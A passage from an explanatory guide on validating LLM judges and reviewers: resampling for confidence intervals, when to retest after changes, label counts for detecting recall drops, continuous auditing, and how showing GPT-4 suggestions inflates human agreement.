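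*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treats the uncertainty more carefully. A judge decided whether the two comments were similar in each of 65,704 pairs from reviews of 82 papers. On labeled pairs, it identified 61 of the 70 similar ones (its recall) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). To get an interval, the researchers recomputed the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of whole papers and new random values for recall and specificity. Comments on the same paper tend to resemble one another, so sampling pairs independently instead of whole papers would make the interval too narrow.

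### When to test again

A team should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the questions, the parser, the threshold or the work under review changes. If only the reviewer has changed, the team can run the new version on the stored items and keep the old labels. New kinds of work need fresh labels, both for this test and for confidence corrections.

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighboring versions in two model families, and only two showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. None of the nine steps between MiniMax releases made a clear difference. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was right on 76.9% of pairs and the smallest on 77.9%. A different model was the best judge on each of three datasets, so retesting is more reliable than using a published ranking.

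The number of labels needed depends on the size of the change. These are approximate numbers of defective items for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90%, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Recall falls to | Same items for both versions | Different items, per version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 62 |
| 80% | 155 | 200 |
| 85% | 470 | 690 |

The middle column applies if the new version also catches some defects the old one missed, equal to 5% of all defects. At a base rate of 10%, people would have to label about 1,550 random items to find 155 defects, so a team should keep every confirmed defect for later tests. A small test can still catch a serious failure, but it can't show that nothing has changed.

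A steady random audit can reveal changes that nobody on the team decided on, such as a provider updating a model or developers starting to write differently. As with trying many thresholds, running an ordinary significance test every week would eventually produce a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method that stays valid however often the team checks the results. In its experiments, people labeled 5%, 10% or 15% of items. The results remained valid even when the judges were biased or all failed on the same 8% of items, because the guarantee depends on choosing the audited items at random. Worse judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

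### Whether people check the judge's labels

Repeated labeling is expensive. Showing people the judge's answers and asking them only to correct the mistakes could reduce the expense, but it can also make people agree with the judge more often. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid online workers, who tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The overlap between people's tags and GPT-4's was 40% when people worked without suggestions. It was between 81% and 87% when other people saw GPT-4's tags first, depending on how the tags were displayed.

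Labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions made the model look much better than it was. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the independent ones. People took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with the suggestions and 54 without, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, people also reported more confidence in their answers.

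The workers were not experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so specialists checking whether a function divides by zero may be harder to sway. Some of the suggestions the workers adopted may also have been right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for what a text reveals about its speaker, the model found examples that people had missed. The annotators in that study saw the model's answer only after giving their own.

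A team can ask reviewers for an answer before and after they see the judge's verdict, and store both. It can use the first answers to measure the judge's accuracy and the second to correct the record. To find out whether reviewers check the findings sent to them, the team can include some that it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers approve.
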